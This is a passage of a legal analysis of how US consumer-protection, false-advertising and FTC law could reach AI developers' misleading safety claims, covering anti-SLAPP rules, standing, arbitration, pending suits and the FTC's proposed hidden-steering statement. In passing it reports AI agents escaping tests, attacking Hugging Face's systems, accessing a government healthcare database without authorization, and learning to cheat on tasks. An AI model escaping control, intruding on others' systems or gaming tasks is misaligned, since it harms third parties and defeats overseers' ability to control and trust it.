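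California exempts enforcement suits brought by public prosecutors in the name of the people from its anti-SLAPP statute. In a case before the California Court of Appeal (2014), a trial judge had applied this exemption to the state's suit over allegedly false credit ratings. OpenAI therefore can't use the statute against the attorney general's suit, though it can still raise a First Amendment defense. These state laws don't affect the FTC when it enforces Section 5 in federal court.

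In 2003, California's legislature found "a disturbing abuse" of the statute and exempted some private suits from it, according to FindLaw's copy of the law. One exemption covers certain suits brought solely in the public interest. It might help the four nonprofits suing AI companies for an injunction, provided they seek nothing for themselves beyond what the public would also get. Another, which closely resembles the *Nike* test, covers suits over a seller's factual claims about its own or a competitor's business, made to customers or people likely to influence them.

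Courts have read this commercial exemption narrowly. *California Supreme Court Narrowly Construes "Commercial Speech" Exemption to Anti-SLAPP Statute* (Burke and Wilcox, 2010) describes a company's suit against a lawyer whose notice sought clients for a possible class action. Although the notice was an advertisement, the exemption did not apply because its claims about defective products concerned the company's business, not the lawyer's. The lawyer could therefore use the early-dismissal law. A developer's false claim about its own monitoring, made on its sales page, should qualify for the exemption. A private plaintiff challenging a safety framework would have to argue at the start of the case that the company wrote it to promote sales.

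In October 2019, Massachusetts's attorney general sued ExxonMobil for allegedly misleading investors about climate risk, misleading consumers about its products' effect on the climate, and greenwashing. ExxonMobil tried to get the case thrown out under the state's early-dismissal law, arguing that the suit punished it for petitioning. Massachusetts defines petitioning broadly enough to include statements likely to enlist public support for government action, so many essays on AI policy would probably count.

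The trial judge refused to dismiss the case because the claims did not rest solely on ExxonMobil's petitioning. In *Commonwealth vs. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2022), Massachusetts's highest court also ruled against ExxonMobil, but on the ground that the state's anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply to the attorney general's enforcement suits. The statute mentions the attorney general only as someone who may support a defendant's motion to dismiss, and courts don't assume that general words such as "party" limit the state's own powers. The court also worried about delay, because such a motion pauses most evidence gathering and the loser can appeal immediately. The suit was already more than two and a half years old when the court ruled.

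The court did not decide whether ExxonMobil's statements were commercial speech. Fossil fuel companies have used the speech and petition clauses as defenses in many other state and local suits, as Horner (2023) describes. Exempting a suit from an early-dismissal law does not rule out those defenses.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

Nike's reaction to its case suggests that liability can silence a company. When it settled, Nike said it would not make its 2002 corporate responsibility report public and would limit its events and media appearances in California, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003). Ann Brick of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the court's definition of commercial speech also covered unions and nonprofits. Silence could do more harm in AI than in shoemaking. A journalist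 can interview factory workers, but often only the developer knows that an agent escaped from a test. If rivals heard about the escape, they might avoid the same failure.

One company's reaction is limited evidence, though, and Nike had an interest in showing that a ruling it opposed did harm. Nike published another responsibility report in 2005. It settled the suit by paying $1.5 million to a factory-monitoring group, when its annual revenue was $10.7 billion. Kasky's lawyer credited the suit with drawing Nike's attention to its factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*. But the head of the monitoring group described Nike's improvements as part of a wider change among clothing brands.

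Immunity from these suits would also do harm by making honest safety claims less credible. Suppose two developers both advertise that they monitor every test run, but only one does so, at $50 million a year. If nobody can sue over the claim, the other saves the $50 million and attracts the same cautious customers. Once customers realize that any developer can make the claim without doing the monitoring, they have little reason to believe either company, and the honest one's spending no longer attracts them.

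The threat of a deception suit mainly discourages a developer from making reassuring factual claims that it hasn't checked. Kennard welcomed that effect, because a company that checks its facts gives the public better information. The threat should not make a developer much more reluctant to admit accurately that its safeguards failed. It also should not do much to deter warnings about extinction, since the First Amendment protects the developer's opinions.

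Early incident reports are the more troubling case. A developer that tells customers about an escape within days will sometimes get details wrong, such as saying that 200 agents were involved when there were 700. SB 53 would excuse a reasonable error of this kind, but the UCL would not. If a court considered the report commercial speech, the developer could therefore be better off waiting until it was certain of the details.

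## Who can sue over a misleading safety claim

Even when the First Amendment does not protect a false safety claim, the company faces legal consequences only if someone has standing, the right to sue over it. Shareholders can sue under securities law. Most other private plaintiffs have to show that the claim cost them money, which is difficult when the danger is mainly to other people.

### Subscribers

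A chatbot subscriber cannot sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. She would normally turn to a state consumer protection statute. California's UCL once let anybody sue on the public's behalf, but in 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition.

In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court explained what those words require. It held that buyers lose money when they purchase a product because of a false label and would not have bought it otherwise. Kwikset had labeled locksets "Made in U.S.A." when some contained Taiwanese screws or pins and others were partly assembled in Mexico. The court rejected a lower court's view that the buyers had lost nothing because they had received locks that they did not claim were overpriced or defective.

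A subscriber can sue even if her chatbot works perfectly and has never harmed her. She must show that she saw the safety claim and that it influenced her decision to subscribe, though it need not have been her only reason. This requirement excludes most people who have never opened a safety framework. A user of a free chatbot has a further problem because she paid nothing. She could argue that she gave the company valuable data, but it is unclear how many courts would count that as lost property.

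The law firm Mayer Brown (2011) thought *Kwikset* further weakened the limits voters had set on who can sue. But the right to sue does not guarantee a refund. The trial judge in *Kwikset* ordered the company to stop using the label but refused to order refunds, partly because customers had used their locks without other complaints. A judge could refuse refunds for similar reasons to customers who had used a chatbot satisfactorily for a year.

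Federal courts also require a "concrete" injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports went to other businesses could recover damages for the false alerts, because nobody outside the company had received the alerts about the other 6,332.

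Overpaying for a subscription is a concrete injury, but reading a false statement usually isn't if it doesn't change what the reader does. A subscriber can't recover damages in federal court just because the company's carelessness made a catastrophe slightly more likely, since the Supreme Court held that a risk that never materialized was not enough. The Court left more room for an injunction against imminent and substantial harm, but a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would probably not qualify.

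### What a 5% safety premium is worth

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a chatbot and falsely advertises that it monitors every test of its models. An economist estimates that 5% of the price reflects customers' belief in that claim. A subscriber has then overpaid by $1 a month, or $12 a year. Filing a lawsuit in federal court costs $405, so she would spend more than 30 times her loss before paying a lawyer.

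A class action makes the claim worth bringing. If a million subscribers each overpaid by $12, they could together seek $12 million, and each would get $9 if their lawyers took a quarter. The company might still gain by skipping the monitoring. If that saved it $50 million a year, the overpayments would exceed its savings only if the class had more than about 4.2 million members.

Proving the 5% is the hard part. The company would point out that rivals charge $20 too, including some that make no such claim, so the promise appears to add nothing to the market price. The subscribers could reply that the company would have had to charge $19 if it had told the truth. They would need a survey that estimates what the company could actually have charged, not just how much people say they value safety. Lululemon's customers lost partly because they had not connected its environmental claims to its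 prices.

The premium theory is attractive to lawyers because a higher price harms every subscriber, including those who never noticed the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Kwikset lowers pleading standard on UCL mislabeling cases* notes that in California's courts, only the people who represent a class have to meet Proposition 64's requirements, though it calls *Kwikset*'s effect on class actions less clear. Federal courts are stricter, because after *TransUnion* every class member must have a concrete injury to recover damages. A company can usually move a nationwide class action worth more than $5 million to federal court.

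### Arbitration clauses

Many subscribers will never get to court, because the terms they accept at sign-up require private arbitration and forbid class actions. OpenAI's late-2024 terms of use, for example, did both for US consumers, but gave new users 30 days to opt out.

The Supreme Court upheld this kind of arrangement in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The Concepcions had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T advertised as free. California treated most class waivers in consumer contracts as unenforceable when the sums were this small, but the Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. A subscriber with a $12 claim would have even less reason than the Concepcions to pursue it alone.

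California law offers a partial way around such a clause. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot take away a consumer's right to seek a "public injunction", which protects the general public from future deception. A subscriber could therefore still ask for an order to stop the false advertising, but not for refunds for all subscribers.

Lawyers can also file thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company usually pays most of the fees, so the cost can force it to negotiate. In 2020, a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant fees of about $9.5 million. That is about $1,900 per claim, or roughly 160 times what the chatbot subscriber lost. Companies have responded by rewriting their terms so that arbitrators handle similar claims in batches.

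An arbitration clause doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. State attorneys general, competitors and advocacy groups can still go to court.

### Competitors

The Lanham Act, a federal statute best known for protecting trademarks, lets businesses sue over false advertising. The Supreme Court explained which businesses qualify in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges, and Static Control sold chips that other companies used to refurbish the cartridges. Static Control alleged that Lexmark had told those companies that using the chips was illegal.

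The Court let Static Control sue even though it did not compete directly with Lexmark. A plaintiff must show that the false advertising directly harmed its sales or commercial reputation, which usually means that deceived customers took their business elsewhere. Consumers can't sue under the Lanham Act, and neither can a business whose only complaint is that an advertisement persuaded it to buy a disappointing product.

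An honest AI developer could meet this test. Suppose the false monitoring claim attracted 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month, and a rival could prove that 30,000 of them would otherwise have chosen its chatbot. The rival would have lost $7.2 million a year in revenue, enough to justify a lawsuit. The rival would also understand the technology better than most regulators. But with several large developers in the market, it would be difficult to prove who lost which customers. The act also covers only "commercial advertising or promotion", so it is more likely to apply to claims on a sales page than to those in a safety framework.

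Developers have a more practical reason not to sue. Any company that sued would have to hand over its own records of escaped agents and skipped tests, and the defendant could countersue over the plaintiff's advertising. Few frontier developers can be confident that their own safety claims would survive that scrutiny. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

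### Advocacy groups

The District of Columbia makes it easiest for advocacy groups to sue. Earth Island used the District's consumer protection statute to sue Coca-Cola on consumers' behalf. In a 2021 case about Hormel's "natural" meats, the D.C. Court of Appeals held that a public interest organization does not need to have been injured itself if it has a sufficient connection to the consumers it represents. A group could use this law to sue over a false claim about AI monitoring without finding a subscriber who had overpaid.

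In California, Proposition 64 requires a group that sues to have lost money or property, but resources it spent responding to the company's conduct can count. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association challenged an insurer's alleged policy of punishing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property because the association had diverted it from other work and had not spent it preparing a lawsuit.

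Four nonprofits are now relying on a similar argument in a UCL suit they filed on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. The nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, say the companies' advancing models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They want a court order barring the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports.

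The companies will probably question this. The doctors' association could count the hours it had spent responding to a single insurer's policy, but the nonprofits must connect their spending to the conduct of each of five companies. A group that already campaigned for safer AI will also find it harder to show that opposing these companies took it away from its planned work. The companies can also point out that Proposition 64 was partly meant to stop suits by people who had never used a product, seen its advertising or dealt with the seller.

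False assurances play only a small part in the nonprofits' case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
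5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A company could do all of these things while telling the public the complete truth. The groups even rely on the companies' candor, quoting executives' warnings about catastrophe and writing that the companies "have been frank" about the danger and "are not wrong". This helps show that the companies knew about the risks, but it would make it awkward to claim that they had misled anyone about them.

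The groups had good reasons to focus on conduct. They do not have to prove that anybody relied on a safety claim, and the order they want would be an unusual remedy for false advertising, because a judge who found that a company had exaggerated its monitoring would normally tell it to correct the statement, not to stop building models. The groups also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. No court had ruled on any of these arguments by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny.

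### Founders and donors: *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI began as a charity, so its donors may have a claim that its customers lack. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two other founders, had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that shared its technology openly.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to enforce the terms of his gifts. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that a donor may now do so too (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost this right by giving much of the money through intermediary funds. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached any conditions to his gifts.

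Musk also had unusually good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A "b-corp" is a kind of for-profit company.) Gonzalez Rogers held that these notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive. A similar note about a testing budget would help a plaintiff challenging a safety promise.

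But Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He said this would streamline the case and keep it focused on OpenAI's charitable mission, according to a court filing quoted in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). He kept his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Michigan Public, 2026).

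Musk lost on May 18, 2026. After a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jurors apparently concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. He had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled", and Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in 2018.

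The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and Musk's lawyer plans to appeal, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The case concerned OpenAI's structure more than its safety practices, although the founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A donor who had paid specifically for safety research would have a claim more directly about safety.

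The deadline for suing is a serious obstacle for anyone who watches a company abandon a safety promise gradually. In California, a person generally has three years to sue for fraud from when she discovered it or should have. Suppose a researcher joined OpenAI because of its July 2023 computing pledge, then read Fortune's report in May 2024 that the safety team had received far less than the promised 20%. If that report was enough to alert her, she would have to sue by May 2027, two months before OpenAI's deadline for keeping the pledge.

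### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue over a misleading safety claim without having lost money, read the claim or signed up for the product. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) relies on a state law that lets him sue over deceptive practices in the public interest. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state also argues that people pay for ChatGPT with their data as well as their money, which would bring free users into the case.

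Florida alleges that OpenAI used its statement that safety is "core to our mission" to assure the public that ChatGPT was safe, while knowing that the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information. On its own, the statement is probably puffery, much like the insurer Cigna's praise of its own integrity. Florida has a better case when it combines the statement with more specific ones, as in its fraud claim, which also cites an OpenAI post telling parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A court could test that assurance against what teenagers experienced.

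The state also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Citing The New Yorker, it says OpenAI's superalignment team received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest machines. But Florida does not include the 20% pledge in its list of deceptive statements. That pledge would be easier to disprove than a mission statement, though it probably influenced fewer people deciding whether to let a teenager use ChatGPT.

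Florida is exempt from the standing rules, but it must still prove its claims. To win on fraud, it would have to show that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances. Florida asserts this in its complaint without identifying anyone who read the mission statement. Its deceptive-practices claim is easier to prove, because it only has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment.

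In September, Florida requested an order that would stop OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders supervised the work. Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want a court to forbid OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Both orders, like the one the nonprofits want, would be hard to justify by deception alone.

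### Bystanders

Those with the worst injuries may have no deception claim. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company presumably lost money investigating and repairing its systems. That is a concrete injury, so *TransUnion* would not bar a suit. But a UCL plaintiff must show that the unfair practice caused her loss, and OpenAI's assurances did not cause the attack. The Lanham Act wouldn't help either, since Hugging Face's loss did not come from customers leaving because of OpenAI's advertising.

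A bystander has a stronger case if someone else relied on the false claim and that reliance led to her injury. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator despite knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. Another district hired him, and a student there alleged that he molested her. She had never seen the references, but the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the districts that wrote them, on a misrepresentation theory, because her school had relied on the references and the danger to students was foreseeable.

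The same reasoning could apply if a hospital gave an AI agent access to its equipment because the developer had falsely promised constant monitoring, and the agent then injured a patient. The patient would not need to have read the promise. But the rule in *Randi W.* covers physical injury, not ordinary financial loss, and it requires someone to have acted on the false statement. Hugging Face cannot meet either condition. Nobody let OpenAI's agents into its systems because of assurances on a web page, so it would have to sue over the attack itself, through a claim such as negligence. California's attorney general can seek penalties for the assurances, but the penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

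## Asking the FTC to act: proposals, complaints and the agency's response

The FTC can sue over a safety claim without having lost money or relied on the claim, but nobody can force it to sue, so people who want it to pursue AI developers have to persuade it. Since 2025, its leaders have shown more interest in political bias in chatbots than in broken safety promises.

### The case for using the FTC

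In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC should take the lead on consumer robots, because Section 5 is broad enough to cover new technology and the agency can work out its rules case by case. He worried about robots that spy on their owners or cannot do what their makers advertise. In *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety* (2025), Serena Booth extends the idea to AI safety, arguing that consumer protection law can push companies to build safer systems if governments enforce and strengthen it. She is responding to calls for new AI safety statutes, which she considers hard to write and easy to evade.

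As Booth argues, developers can evade a law such as SB 53 by putting less in their frameworks, but they can avoid a deception claim the same way. Section 5 has the advantage of also covering sales pages, where companies have a commercial reason to keep making promises.

Other proposals are more specific. Kelley Drye suggested in 2023 that the FTC compare companies' conduct with the pledges they repeat to customers. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF propose using test results as evidence for claims that developers already make (*In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, 2026). They cite researchers who want to turn the "model card", a short technical summary of a model, into a list of safety claims with the evidence for each, so others can check whether the evidence still holds. This fits the FTC's substantiation rule well.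 A developer that says its model refuses dangerous requests would have to produce the tests. However, the groups warn that many current benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Bilal Sayyed (2026) suggests that the agency find out what AI companies promise and what consumers expect before it settles on a policy. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such information from companies without accusing them of anything. He was writing about biased answers, but a study would be at least as useful for safety claims, because there is little evidence about whether those claims influence subscribers.

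All these proposals depend on the FTC being willing to act. Hartzog could also assume that buyers cared, because the robots he discussed mainly threatened their owners. The FTC could not assume that buyers care about a promise that mainly protects other people.

### How outside complaints work

Anyone may ask the FTC to investigate a company, without a lawyer or a special form. An advocacy group typically sends a legal memorandum that compares the company's statements with its conduct and asks for particular remedies. The group does not become a party to any case that follows. The FTC usually investigates in private and does not have to reply to the request.

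Courts rarely force the agency to act either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2012, after Google announced that it would combine users' data across its services, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued to make the FTC enforce its order against Google over Google Buzz. A federal judge applied this rule and dismissed the suit within weeks.

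EPIC had done better with its original complaints. It complained about Facebook's new privacy settings in December 2009 and about Google Buzz in February 2010, a week after it launched. The FTC announced its Buzz settlement in March 2011 and its Facebook settlement that November, and mentioned EPIC's complaints both times. The complaints may not have caused the cases, since both controversies were already in the news. But each gave the agency a theory it could use by comparing specific promises with a specific practice that affected millions of people.

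The best-known complaint against a frontier developer was less focused. In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. The group called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and cited risks that OpenAI had described in the model's system card. The system card was useful evidence that GPT-4 was dangerous, but it did little to show deception because OpenAI had disclosed those risks publicly.

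In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and had sent it a 20-page demand for records. The agency asked about ChatGPT's false statements about real people and about OpenAI's data security. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the investigation, which does not seem to have led to a public case. Three years later, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cited five cases in describing the FTC's record on AI, none of them against OpenAI or another frontier developer.

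Later complaints have mostly concerned harm to chatbots' users. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. That September, the FTC used Section 6(b) to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. Those questions resemble questions about safety testing, but they don't address catastrophic risk. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, it relied on California's SB 53 instead of Section 5.

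Even EPIC has not asked the FTC to pursue broken safety pledges as deception. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), it accuses all seven companies that first signed the White House commitments of failing to meet them, but presents this as a reason for states to pass laws. A complaint to the FTC would need more detail, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence that OpenAI had passed most of their tests. EPIC would have to pick one commitment, show that a company told customers it was keeping that commitment, and prove that it was not.

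### What the FTC could order

The FTC usually cannot seek a penalty for a first deception unless the company has broken a specific FTC rule or ignored a formal warning, as in the bamboo cases. Companies sometimes agree to pay anyway in a settlement, as DoNotPay did.

In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. For decades, the agency had asked federal courts to order refunds under a provision that lets courts issue a "permanent injunction". One court used it to order the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision lets courts stop illegal conduct but not order refunds for it.

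The FTC can still seek refunds for a misleading safety claim through a slower process. It must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that sincerely believed it monitored every test could therefore be liable for deception without owing its customers refunds.

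In 2025, the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Suppose an order forbids a developer to misrepresent its monitoring, and the developer then leaves a false claim about it on a sales page for 200 days. Counting by the day, the developer could owe up to about $10.6 million. That would hurt a start-up, but a large developer might save more than that by skipping the monitoring. The FTC could ask for far more by counting each customer who saw the page as a separate violation, though a judge might find that excessive.

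FTC orders typically last 20 years and can cover more than the claim that prompted them. An order over false statements about monitoring could also bar a developer from misrepresenting its outside testing and require an independent assessor. For a company that publishes new safety claims every few months, those terms might matter more than a fine.

The FTC has occasionally gone further and made companies delete AI models. It alleged that the photo app Everalbum had falsely told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. That remedy makes sense when a company obtained its training data by deception. A false claim about monitoring does not help to train a model, so the FTC would struggle to justify the same order against a frontier developer that made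 one.

### The agency's changing priorities

In January 2025, the last month of Lina Khan's term as chair, FTC staff published a blog post on AI and consumer harm. They wrote that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and were more worried about fraud, surveillance, discrimination, and tools that decide whether someone gets a job or a loan. They also told companies to assess and reduce potential harm before and after releasing a model.

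The post does not rule out a case over a safety promise. The FTC would not need any view about extinction to prove that a developer falsely claimed to monitor every test. But the post suggests that staff would have looked first for harm consumers were already suffering.

That same month, the FTC referred a complaint about the safety of Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. Ferguson, then a commissioner and later Khan's successor, dissented, writing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that Utah, Texas and Arkansas accused Snap of calling My AI safe for children when it gave a supposed 13-year-old sexual advice. If the federal complaint was similar, Ferguson rejected a fairly ordinary deception claim about safety, but it may have rested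 on another theory.

In December 2025, Ferguson's FTC set aside an order imposed about a year earlier on Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The agency had alleged in 2024 that customers could use the tool to produce detailed fake reviews. It concluded that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The FTC had objected to what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, not to anything Rytr told them. Under Ferguson, the agency has kept bringing cases over false advertising, such as those against Workado and Air AI. The Rytr decision is therefore less reassuring for a developer that lies about its safeguards than for one that merely sells a dangerous product.

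In September 2026, FTC Chairman Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He was questioning their motives for lobbying, so his doubts don't show that he cares whether they follow their safety frameworks.

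### The proposed statement on hidden steering

The FTC's most ambitious theory about AI concerns ideology. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving users' problems, and so imply that the systems aim to produce the best output they can.
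2. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it.
3. A company that steers the system toward other, undisclosed objectives defeats that expectation.
4. This is likely to deceive consumers unless the company prominently discloses what it is doing.

Steering could include changing answers to promote an ideology, placate critics, or avoid liability under a state law, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), refusals to produce illegal content and restrictions that prevent cyberattacks generally do not count either, but a company could still deceive people by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

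The Cato Institute notes that the FTC had used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. In both cases, the agency inferred a promise of neutrality from how the company presented its service.

Moriarty, who once advised Khan, emphasizes that the theory concerns companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company could give its chatbot left-wing views if it had not expressly or implicitly promised otherwise. The dispute is mostly over how easily the FTC may find an implied promise.

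### Objections to the statement

The FTC has little evidence of what consumers expect. It wrote that consumers accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts that mattered. People may skip checking because they are busy or lazy, so the figure does not show what they believe about a developer's objectives. Sayyed adds that the FTC cites only one news story, about an Anthropic employee's remarks, as evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts.

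The best objection to the statement relies on the FTC's own rules. The agency may infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise, it needs evidence such as a survey. It also cannot easily attribute one promise to a whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC's own examples include different promises, with xAI advertising "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising a "safe" model.

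The three groups also argue that a language model has no neutral version for a company to distort. After its initial training, a model can continue text but is not much use as an assistant. Developers make it useful through further training, which is often based on people's judgments about which answers are better and requires choices about values. The groups compare the statement to a rule requiring newspapers to either satisfy the government that they are accurate or print a warning that they are not. They note that a future FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate change.

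Szóka and colleagues argue that a disclosure would not cure the constitutional problem, because the government generally cannot make companies describe their own opinions as bias. ICLE argues that consumers already have plenty of warning, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others say in their terms or policies that their systems make mistakes. That is a weak answer to the FTC's complaint, because a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does not reveal that its developer has deliberately slanted it.

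EPIC objects to the FTC's suggestion that a company might deceive users by adjusting its system to comply with state anti-discrimination laws. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company is more likely to deceive them by breaking it. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents thought businesses should have to show that the AI they use in hiring, lending and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows support for such a rule, but people might support it because they do not trust companies to behave well without one.

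The critics would still apply deception law to AI companies. ICLE accepts careful cases over concrete, material advertising claims, and the three advocacy groups accept the FTC's power over marketing claims and statements about security. A false claim that "we monitor every test" would fall within both categories.

### Whether selling an AI system implies that it is safe

The FTC's theory could apply well beyond ideology. Moriarty suggests that users may also reasonably expect a company to keep their data secure, or to recommend products for their benefit rather than an advertiser's. By the same logic, a company that sells an AI agent for office work might imply that the agent will not break into other people's computers, and that somebody can stop it if it tries.

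Materiality is easier to argue for safety claims than for claims of ideological neutrality. Sayyed objects to the FTC presuming that an implied promise of neutrality is material, because its 1983 statement calls for special caution with many implied claims. But he accepts that the presumption properly applies to claims about safety. The FTC would still have to prove that customers believed the promise had been made. A survey might well show that businesses using agents believed this, but it would probably also show that few chatbot subscribers had thought about how the developer tests unreleased models.

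Selling a product is also not enough to imply a promise that it is safe. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied it was reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat the maker's silence as deceptive, because nearly any omission could then count as deception. Moriarty thinks the 2026 statement relies on much the same kind of broad implied claim. To avoid this problem in a safety case, the FTC would need something more than the sale, such as the developer advertising its agents as "safe to leave running overnight".

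The exemption for technical limits creates another gap. A developer that trains an agent to discourage customers from switching to a rival is engaged in hidden steering. But suppose an agent learns during training to cheat on difficult tasks, although the developer tried to prevent it. Neither the customer nor the developer chose that objective, so the FTC would probably treat the cheating more like a mistaken answer. Much of the research on AI safety concerns this second kind of failure. If the developer knew about the cheating and advertised an agent that "does exactly what you ask", the FTC could challenge the advertisement without a new legal theory.

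The statement might even discourage some precautions. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective just as much as an ideological answer does. The FTC exempts refusals of content that the First Amendment does not protect, but much information about dangerous viruses is lawful speech. A developer that quietly made its model less helpful on that subject might therefore fall outside the exemption. The obvious remedy is to disclose the restriction, and Sayyed wants the FTC to make clear that safety training and refusals consistent with a company's published policies are lawful.

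Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot presume a statement is material if the company made it under political pressure, such as at a congressional hearing, because the statement may not reflect what customers want. This objection could also weaken a case over safety pledges, because AI companies could make the same argument about the White House commitments. The argument would not work for a company that later voluntarily put the commitments on its sales page.

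### The statement's status and the FTC's independence

As far as the public record shows, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has not been finalized. Comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August. A final version would tell companies how the FTC intends to use Section 5, but courts would interpret the law for themselves. A binding rule would require a much slower process with hearings and judicial review.

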